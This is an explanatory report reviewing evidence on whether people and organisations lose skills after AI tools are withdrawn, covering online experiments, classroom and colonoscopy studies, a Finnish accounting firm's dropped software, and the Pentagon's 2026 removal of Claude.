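Whether people perform worse after losing AI seems, so far, to depend on what they used it for. People who let AI do a task they were practising or learning have usually done worse without it than people who never used it, while those who used it for explanations have often done as well or better. There is much less evidence about experienced professionals. The best-known result is a drop in how often Polish doctors found precancerous growths, though the drop may have had other causes. A later Norwegian trial found no clear drop.

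### Taking AI away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. The first gave 354 people 15 fraction problems, which took about 13 minutes. Some worked alone throughout, while the others had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so people could get the correct answer just by typing "answer?". After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems unaided. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

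The researchers repeated this with 667 people and a slightly different procedure. They then tried it on 201 people, using reading comprehension questions (five with AI and three without). The table gives the results for the last three questions in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved by people who never had it | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by people who never had it |
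|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who lost AI solved fewer problems than the control group in all three experiments, and each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. They also skipped more problems, although in the repeated experiment that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

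The 17-point gap in the original fractions experiment is probably much too large. The researchers wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, along with people who failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, since AI could solve the problems for people who couldn't solve them themselves. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weaker participants who had been dropped from the control group.

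By a rough calculation, if the groups were equally able to begin with, the AI group kept about 44 people who would have been dropped from the control group. If those 44 had solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 would have solved 75%, the same as the control group. If the 44 had solved a fifth, the others would have solved about 69%, about five points below the control group.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the repeated experiment. Everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers dropped people who solved none of them. This excluded similar shares of the two groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without), and the gap was six points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was seven points. The effect therefore seems real but modest, since six points over three problems means one extra unsolved problem for every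 five or six people.

### Less skill or less effort

About half of each gap comes from problems that people skipped. In the original experiment, for example, the share of problems left unsolved was 17 percentage points higher among people who lost AI, and skipped problems accounted for nine of those points. Some people would have failed the problems they skipped anyway, but others may have been able to solve them and not bothered.

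Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping. People who have been getting answers in seconds may now find unaided work slow. They have also had less chance to struggle through a problem and discover that they can solve it. Either could happen at work too, but the participants had unusually little reason to persist because they could skip problems without penalty, while a claims handler with customers waiting can't skip a claim.

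The rest of the gap may come from missed practice. By the time of the test, the control group had done 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand, and one of the three test problems exactly repeated one of them. The AI users may have been no worse at fractions than when they arrived. This still counts as skill erosion as defined here, because comparable people who never used AI did better, but a few practice problems might have repaired it.

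Suddenly losing help may also disrupt people's performance. In the later two experiments, the control group had a sidebar too, with worked examples or reading tips, which the researchers removed at the same point as the AI. This made the groups' experiences more similar, but losing a few tips is very different from losing a program that gives you the answers. Researchers could separate the disruption from the effects of using AI by promising AI to another group and then not providing it.

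In the repeated fractions experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most had asked it for answers, and those participants did worst after the assistant was removed.

| How people used AI | Share of the AI group | Solved unaided afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
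| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, for comparison | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. Those who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as the control group but scored 12 points higher. AI can't have caused that difference, so it must come from chance or from the sort of person who turns down answers. Those who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group, and some of that gap may also reflect who they were. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but three easy problems are a poor guide to how hard someone will try later.

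People don't forget how to do fractions in 10 to 15 minutes. A session that short can show that AI changes what people do next, but not what happens to a skill over months of daily use. The researchers also tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. Regular use could make the effect larger if people practise less and less, or smaller if they learn when to work alone.

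Longer experiments are rarer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one that ran for several weeks. Participants did better while they had AI, but their accuracy before each use did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items straight after using it declined from week to week. This decline could be a sign of growing harm, though participants may also have become bored.

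### Learning a skill with AI

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study already knew how to do fractions. Someone who uses AI while learning a skill might never acquire it, which was the worry about juniors.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in a Turkish high school that tested whether students perform worse after losing AI than if they had never used it. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

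KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and that the safeguards in the other version largely prevented the harm.

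The tutor group's results also show that assisted performance can be a poor measure of unaided ability. These students did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but no better on the test. An employer who judges staff by their work with AI could easily overestimate how well they would cope in an outage.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found a smaller version of the same problem. Participants could choose whether to ask for AI in the middle part of the study. Those who did gave an average of 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute after losing AI than they had while using it. Without it, they gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked for it. But people who find puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask for help, so this comparison is much weaker evidence of erosion than a randomised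 trial.

Adults learning a skill for work can have the same trouble as the Turkish students. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers AI while they learned an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). According to Engineer's Codex, the study had 52 professional programmers, and those with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards. Any time they saved on the task was too small to rule out chance.

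The largest difference was in questions about debugging, or finding and fixing mistakes in code. Programmers need this skill to check an AI system's work while it is running and to take over when it isn't. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways participants worked with AI, three of which seemed to preserve learning because people stayed mentally engaged. As in the fractions experiment, participants had chosen these habits themselves.

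### When people learn from AI

AI can also leave people better at unaided work, in which case erosion is negative. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI and forbade it for the rest. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, also without AI.

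Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their unaided essays higher too. Only about 70% of them had used AI, so the average effect on those who did may have been larger.

The logs of students' conversations with ChatGPT help explain why this trial's results differed so much from those of the trial in Turkey. Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the users as working with AI and only 9% as having it do the work for them; most of the rest did both. Those who had AI do the work handed in better essays on the first day but had lost their advantage a week later. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because there were few such users and they chose to work this way.

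The kind of task probably matters as well. A clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but learning to solve equations or debug code takes practice. The time spent learning matters too. It was about the same for both groups of undergraduates, but students at home can use AI to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned.

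That study also shows how unsupervised tests can mislead researchers. After ChatGPT's release, students remembered less on supervised tests of problems that AI can easily solve. On unsupervised tests of such problems, their odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, probably because many were using AI during the test. An employer who emails staff a test of their unaided skills may have the same problem.

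In a trial described in University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, law students who had used AI to combine legal materials also did better on a later analysis without it. The researchers suggested that AI had given them a stronger foundation for the later work. If so, the students may have understood that case better without improving at legal reasoning in general, and the advantage might not carry over to a new case.

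Contractor and Reyes mention another experiment, by Autor and colleagues, in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may be better at seeing why a suggested change is an improvement. If the result holds more widely, AI will do less to improve the unaided skills of junior workers, who most need to develop them.

These experiments suggest that AI can leave people less able to work alone, but doesn't always, and that the same chatbot can have either effect depending on how someone uses it. Most participants were learning something new or doing short exercises, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether experienced workers lose skills they have had for years.

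### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most direct evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for cancer and for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer.

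*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

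Doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This could matter a great deal to patients, since doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

The earlier rate of 28.4% is only a stand-in for N, however. With AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. If N was 28.4%, then lost assistance was 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points and erosion was 28.4 − 22.4 = 6 points. That would mean the doctors did worse with AI than they would have done if they had never used it, which could happen if AI made them less attentive even while it was on. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. If the same doctors would have found adenomas in 24% of those patients without ever using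 AI, then erosion was only 1.6 points and lost assistance was 1.3.

The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop in detection, though it can't correct for unrecorded differences.

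The doctors' workload had also increased. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said this could have left them tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

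The five women among the 19 doctors account for much of the drop. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would harm women's skills so much more. The women's initial rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back towards the average with or without AI.

Other measures of performance fell less clearly or not at all. The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It may be easier to reconcile if inattentive doctors mainly miss small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classed the Polish finding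 as a signal that needs further testing, which seems about right.

### Colonoscopies in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

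| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, performance after AI was removed was almost the same as at the start. The group's unadjusted average was higher in the final stage because the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in that stage. The experienced doctors barely changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither lasting learning nor lasting erosion of skill.

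This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out erosion. The researchers planned for enough examinations to have an 87% chance of detecting a five-point improvement, so they could easily have missed a smaller change. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The rate before was 28.3%, and the interval is compatible with a rate afterwards of anywhere between about 23% and 31%. A drop of five points, almost as large as the Polish one, is just within this range. The results for the inexperienced doctors are also uncertain, partly because three of them did so few examinations in the final stage.

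The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as estimated by the doctor |
| When the researchers measured unaided work | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
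| Time covered | About six months | About three and a half years |
| Comparison group that never used AI | None | None |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably timing. The Polish doctors knew they would have AI again on another day, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to get used to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may cause a drop in performance that disappears some time after doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish study would be the better guide to an outage, when people are still used to having help. The Norwegian study would be more relevant to a system's retirement, after which people have time to readjust.

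The size of the growths may also matter. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook very small adenomas, this would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. Small adenomas are also less likely to be dangerous, so the harm to patients would be smaller than a six-point drop suggests.

The experienced Norwegian doctors are also a poor test of losing a useful tool, because AI hadn't improved their detection. The inexperienced doctors had come to benefit from AI, but they were still learning, and their final examinations took place about 17 months after their initial ones on average. They might have improved over that time if they had never used AI, in which case an unchanged detection rate would hide some loss of skill, as the insurer's old figures did. The researchers found no sign that detection improved with time, but with seven doctors they may have missed an improvement.

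Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The evidence is weak because the study included only six doctors and didn't assign them to their training at random. It does suggest that AI that points something out and leaves the doctor to decide what it is may work more like a teacher than like a chatbot that gives the answer.

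A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then remove the AI and test both groups that day and again a few weeks later. This would show whether using AI erodes doctors' skills and how quickly any lost skill returns. Hospitals may be reluctant to deny AI to half their doctors for that long, particularly if it helps them find cancers.

### Four days without a language model

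When a system disappears, people may put a task off, ask a colleague or settle for worse work. Experiments and detection rates leave out much of this. Oh and colleagues studied ten people in South Korea, aged 22 to 36, who gave up language models for four working days. They asked them to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and interviewed them afterwards. Six of the participants were students, and the others included a DJ, a junior developer and an English teacher.

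Many participants had forgotten how long tasks take without AI. The English teacher became nervous when she saw how much longer it took to find materials, and others in her position rearranged their schedules or worked overtime. Web searches seemed like hard work because participants had to think of the right keywords and piece the results together. Several lowered their standards instead of taking more time. One graduate student, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, decided that her emails didn't need to be perfect.

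Some participants waited for the study to end. The same student put off tasks until then, which worked because she knew the end date, but she couldn't have planned this way in an outage of unknown length. Participants were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they saw it as burdening them. When they did ask, some found the help better than what they got from a language model. One participant thought people would talk to each other more if the study went on for a year.

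The four days had other benefits. Participants understood their work better because they had to reason through each step themselves, and they felt that the results were more their own. Having less time also made them decide what mattered. Some realised that they had been handing over tasks central to their profession. The graduate student, by contrast, saw no need to learn to write code without AI because, as a researcher, she doesn't expect ever to have to. This is the adaptation view, and it may well be right in her case.

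All ten participants thought that language models had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. These accounts are worth taking seriously, but people are poor judges of what they could have done if they had never used AI. The researchers didn't measure anyone's performance or include a comparison group, so the diaries can't show how much of the participants' trouble came from losing skills.

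They may also understate it. The researchers recruited people who were willing to go without AI, much as METR did with its developers, and excluded one person who broke the rules. An undergraduate told them that she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week. She had never done one without ChatGPT, didn't think she could, and didn't much want to learn.

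## What happens when an organisation removes a system it depends on?

People who give up language models for four days know when they will get them back, but an organisation that removes a system for good has to find another way of doing the work. It may also have to rebuild procedures and software that relied on the old system. Researchers and journalists have followed two such removals fairly closely. In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm dropped a program that its managers thought the firm could easily do without. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, and officials expected this to be difficult.

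### A firm drops its accounting software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is a study of the accounting firm based on 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. The researchers were asking accountants about automation in general and came across the loss of skill by accident. They later held more interviews, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25. They don't name the firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees and does other companies' accounts.

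The program handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. In Finland, a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and a different amount for tax. Suppose it buys a machine for €100,000 and records €20,000 a year in its accounts but only €15,000 a year for tax. After three years the two totals differ by €15,000. Someone has to track the difference, because a mismatch that has built up over many years is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

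Accountants only had to enter the details of each asset and choose a depreciation method, and the program calculated both sets of figures and produced a completed tax form. It also supplied answers to questions tax officials were likely to ask. Unlike a language model, it followed fixed rules, and it rarely failed. The firm used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, starting in 2008, according to the 2023 paper.

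In 2015 managers replaced both this program and the firm's main accounting system with a single new system so that everyone would use the same one. The new system had no functions designed for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in Excel.

### What the accountants could no longer do

Before the change, the accountants told managers which features they wanted in the new system. Managers ignored some of these requests, and the accountants couldn't ask for features they didn't know the old program had. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation.

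The old program had made these entries automatically. After the change nobody made them, and the accountant said it took a year for anyone to notice. The tax office and clients had started asking about balance sheets that didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to work out the missing entries. Another accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

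One of the accountants had handled fixed assets by hand before the firm bought the program, but had forgotten how. Another had started this work after the program was in place and had never learned. Rohde's worry about juniors had come true on a small scale, even though the firm had kept employing people and had offered them training.

Some of the accountants' difficulties came from losing the program's help. Fixed-asset accounting takes a long time by hand even for an expert, which is why the firm had bought the program. But that doesn't explain why nobody knew about a required entry. This looks like skill erosion, provided that comparable accountants who had never used the program would have known about it. An official at the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that in principle every accountant should be able to manage depreciation. That is a professional standard,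 and the researchers had no comparison group to show what accountants who had never used the program actually knew. They also relied on people's memories, and only four of their interviewees had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

### How reliance led to the loss of skill

The 2023 paper explains the loss with a causal loop diagram, which shows how each change leads to the next and eventually back to the first. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted a standard pattern called "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy for a symptom weakens the lasting remedy. Their example is someone who treats tiredness with caffeine and neglects sleep and exercise. At the accounting firm, it worked like this:

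1. Fixed-asset accounting is laborious, so the firm gives it to a program, which lightens the work immediately.
2. The program is reliable, so the accountants become complacent.
3. They stop following how the program reaches its figures, keeping up with tax law and checking the reports carefully.
4. They forget what they knew and don't learn the new rules.
5. Doing the work by hand would now be harder than before, which gives them more reason to rely on the program.

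A second feedback loop involved the managers. The program made the firm more efficient and did no visible harm, so they saw little need to enforce training. This gave the accountants even less reason to keep up their knowledge.

The diagram also includes a loop that builds skill. People who do a task attentively get better at it, so the task becomes less of a burden. Building skill this way takes much longer than installing a program, and a busy firm will be tempted not to wait. Accountants can use the program and still build skill if they take the trouble to understand what it does. Some organisations, such as hospitals, may also face outside pressure to keep their staff competent, however well their software works.

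The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show how quickly skills fade or when a firm can no longer go back. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish when the erosion happened. In the fifth step, going back was becoming harder, but the accountants didn't feel it because they weren't doing the task by hand. Nobody had to deal with the difficulty until 2015.

### Why nobody had noticed

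People often discover that they have forgotten something when they get it wrong, but the program left the accountants few chances to make mistakes. Before the firm bought it, errors in the tax reports had been common and the accountants had regularly dealt with the tax office. Afterwards the office had few questions, and one accountant answered those by copying the program's suggested text. The tax office was checking the program's work, so the drop in questions did not show how much the accountants knew.

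The firm had taken some precautions. It made one accountant responsible for keeping the others up to date, and the program had a function that explained its calculations. The accountants rarely used this function, though knowing it was there may have reassured them. One often stopped listening during training because she expected the program to handle any new rules. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge left soon after the firm dropped the program, when the others needed that person most.

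Managers never tested the accountants' knowledge of fixed assets. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, was surprised to find that some accountants could explain a figure only by saying that it came from the program's report. If she had asked each of them to work out one client's figures by hand every year, she would probably have found out much sooner. She couldn't have seen the problem in the firm's results, because the program had improved them.

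### How the firm recovered

The accountants studied tax law and the program's manual, and worked through difficult cases together. They could still open the old program to look at past clients' data, and they copied its forms into Excel to work out how it calculated its figures. They wrote manuals to record what they learned. The firm sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce, and this time made attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

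After the change, one accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping spent most of her time on fixed assets, and she didn't like it. Her team leader valued the knowledge the team had regained and called the change a "return to the roots". But he also said that the firm now made almost no profit on fixed-asset work, and that automation was the way to go.

The accountants asked for automation too. Managers resisted at first because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The managers had a point, since accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive work in the new system while keeping up the accountants' skills. This seems a sensible compromise, and the firm could have adopted it in 2008.

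A company that loses an AI model may find it harder to recover than the accountants did. They could consult the old program and look up its rules in the law, and its maker was willing to help. When a provider retires a language model, customers usually can't run it again to see how it would have handled a case. Even if they saved its answers, they may be unable to work out a rule that produced them.

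### Why capability does not return by itself

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes what can remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system. It divides this debris into six kinds, including damaged trust and misleading data. Capability debris is the loss of human judgement and expertise. Procedural debris consists of routines that still follow the system's logic, such as a checklist based on categories the system introduced.

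Frimpong writes that "the absence of the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced." Organisations often assume that this capacity will return on its own, but they have to find or train skilled people. Experienced staff may have left, and those who remain may lack confidence in their own decisions.

The reasoning is sound, but Frimpong adds little evidence for it. He supports the claim about capability with the 2018 study of the accounting firm, so his paper doesn't provide a second case. One of his own examples is an Amazon tool for rating job applicants, which the company abandoned because it was biased against women. He acknowledges that no independently verified account exists of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards.

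His other example is a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and by 2021 the government had compensated fewer than half of the victims it recognised. The case shows that withdrawing a system doesn't undo the harm it has done, but it isn't evidence that officials had forgotten how to assess a claim.

Frimpong also proposes a checklist for withdrawing AI systems, which includes preserving a record of their decisions and deciding who is responsible for any remaining problems. The accounting firm benefited from having such a record, but it might have avoided a year of missing entries if someone had first listed everything the program did and assigned each task to a person.

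### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The two later fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 a senior official said the government might end the partnership but would need an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

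Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In August, a judge in California ruled against the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the risk designation in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

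The Pentagon called Claude a significant risk but gave itself six months to remove it. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, the Pentagon had already used Claude to support operations against Iran and kept using it after the risk designation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he didn't want troops to lose important tools during major combat operations (Fortune, 2026).

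This fits the argument that organisations tolerate more risk from a system they depend on. An immediate ban would have disrupted operations, so the Pentagon accepted the risk for longer. But officials may also have thought the risk wasn't urgent. Hegseth was concerned that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with military operations, but the military had already been working under those restrictions.

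### Four costs of replacing Claude

A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on the military's classified networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple. The difficult part is everything around the model. The burden of switching has at least four components, which fall on different people and take different amounts of time.

The first is lost know-how. An official told Reuters that some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Excel. This was slower, but they could evidently still do it, so the official was probably describing the loss of a tool rather than the loss of a skill. Claude had been on the classified networks for less than a year and a half. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the military used it more like a chatbot on top of existing software than as an independent agent.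 Much of the older software was therefore still in place.

Rebuilding was a bigger problem. Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's Claude Code. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Other developers expected to lose agents they had created to sift through data. Even people who remember how to do the work may have to spend weeks recreating the tools that did it.

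Replacement models also needed approval before they could run on classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting, but Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertifying systems could take months.

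Finally, people have to learn how the new model fails. Suppose Claude sometimes leaves items out of long lists but copies figures correctly, while its replacement includes every item but gets some figures wrong. An analyst who has learned to count the items and trust the figures will miss most of the new model's mistakes. Kahn worried that this would make automation bias slightly more likely in the early stages. People who had adapted closely to Claude would have more to relearn.

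Some of this work can overlap. Suppose approval takes six months, rebuilding takes four, and relearning takes two once the new model is in use. A team that rebuilds its workflows while it waits for approval will need eight months instead of 12. Halving the rebuilding time would not shorten this further. Halving the approval time would reduce the total to six months, because rebuilding would then take longer than approval. So even when a team depends heavily on a model, the approval process can determine how long it takes to leave.

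### Where the Pentagon stood in September

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move off Anthropic was about 90% complete for classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline had passed on 2 September, so even by Michael's account it missed the deadline for some systems, unless it had exempted them.

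Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. This contradicts the predictions of some contractors, one of whom had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. The models may have improved in the meantime. If users were comparing a new ChatGPT with a version of Claude from before the order, they might have liked a new Claude better too.

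Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to describe the move as a success. It also isn't clear what the 90% refers to. If 90 of 100 systems have moved but the other ten do half of the work, users still rely on Claude for that half. His figure is still the best available, and it suggests that the Pentagon could replace Claude faster than some contractors expected.

Another official was less satisfied. This official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. The government system was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, where the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two additional models became available there only on 31 August. The complaint is therefore mostly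 about the tools around the model. An organisation can give its staff an equally good model and still leave them much less productive if they lack those tools.

### Dependence, procedure and delay

The security reviews slowed the removal, but they weren't a sign of dependence, because a new model would have had to go through them even if nobody had needed Claude. They did make dependence worse, however. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the classified networks, so the staff who used those networks couldn't simply switch to one of the capable models other companies had.

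Dependence does explain why workflows and agents have to be rebuilt, and it explains some of the delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. If those workflows relied on Claude, each new one added to the work of replacing it.

Others delayed because they hoped they wouldn't have to leave. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Suppose moving would take such an agency 1,000 hours, and there is a 40% chance of a settlement that makes it unnecessary. The agency would spend 1,000 hours if it started immediately, but an average of 600 if it waited, as long as it could still finish in time. Waiting may therefore make sense even for an agency that could manage well without Claude.

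*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was not entirely united over Anthropic, and that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This disagreement gave people some reason to hope. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another provider or stay ready to return to Claude quickly.

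Some staff preferred Claude and thought the order was a mistake. Like METR's developers, they did not want to work without it, though they may have been able to. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Some smaller companies moved much faster. Within days of the ban, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. Many had large defence contracts to protect, which gave them a strong incentive to act quickly, and they may also have had fewer systems to rebuild. Their response suggests that other organisations were reluctant at least partly because they had weaker incentives to leave.

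### How long removal takes

The answer depends on whether removal means that people have stopped using the system, that they have replaced it, or that they work as well as they did before. Each stage can come long after the previous one.

| Organisation | What it had achieved | Time since the decision or change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies backed by J2 Ventures | Backed away from using Claude for defence work | Days |
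| Pentagon | Added ChatGPT and Grok to its unclassified portal | Almost six months |
| Pentagon | Moved about 90% of its classified systems, according to Michael | Just over six months |
| Accounting firm | Noticed that required entries were missing | About a year |
| Accounting firm | Clearly improved the accountants' skills | About two years |

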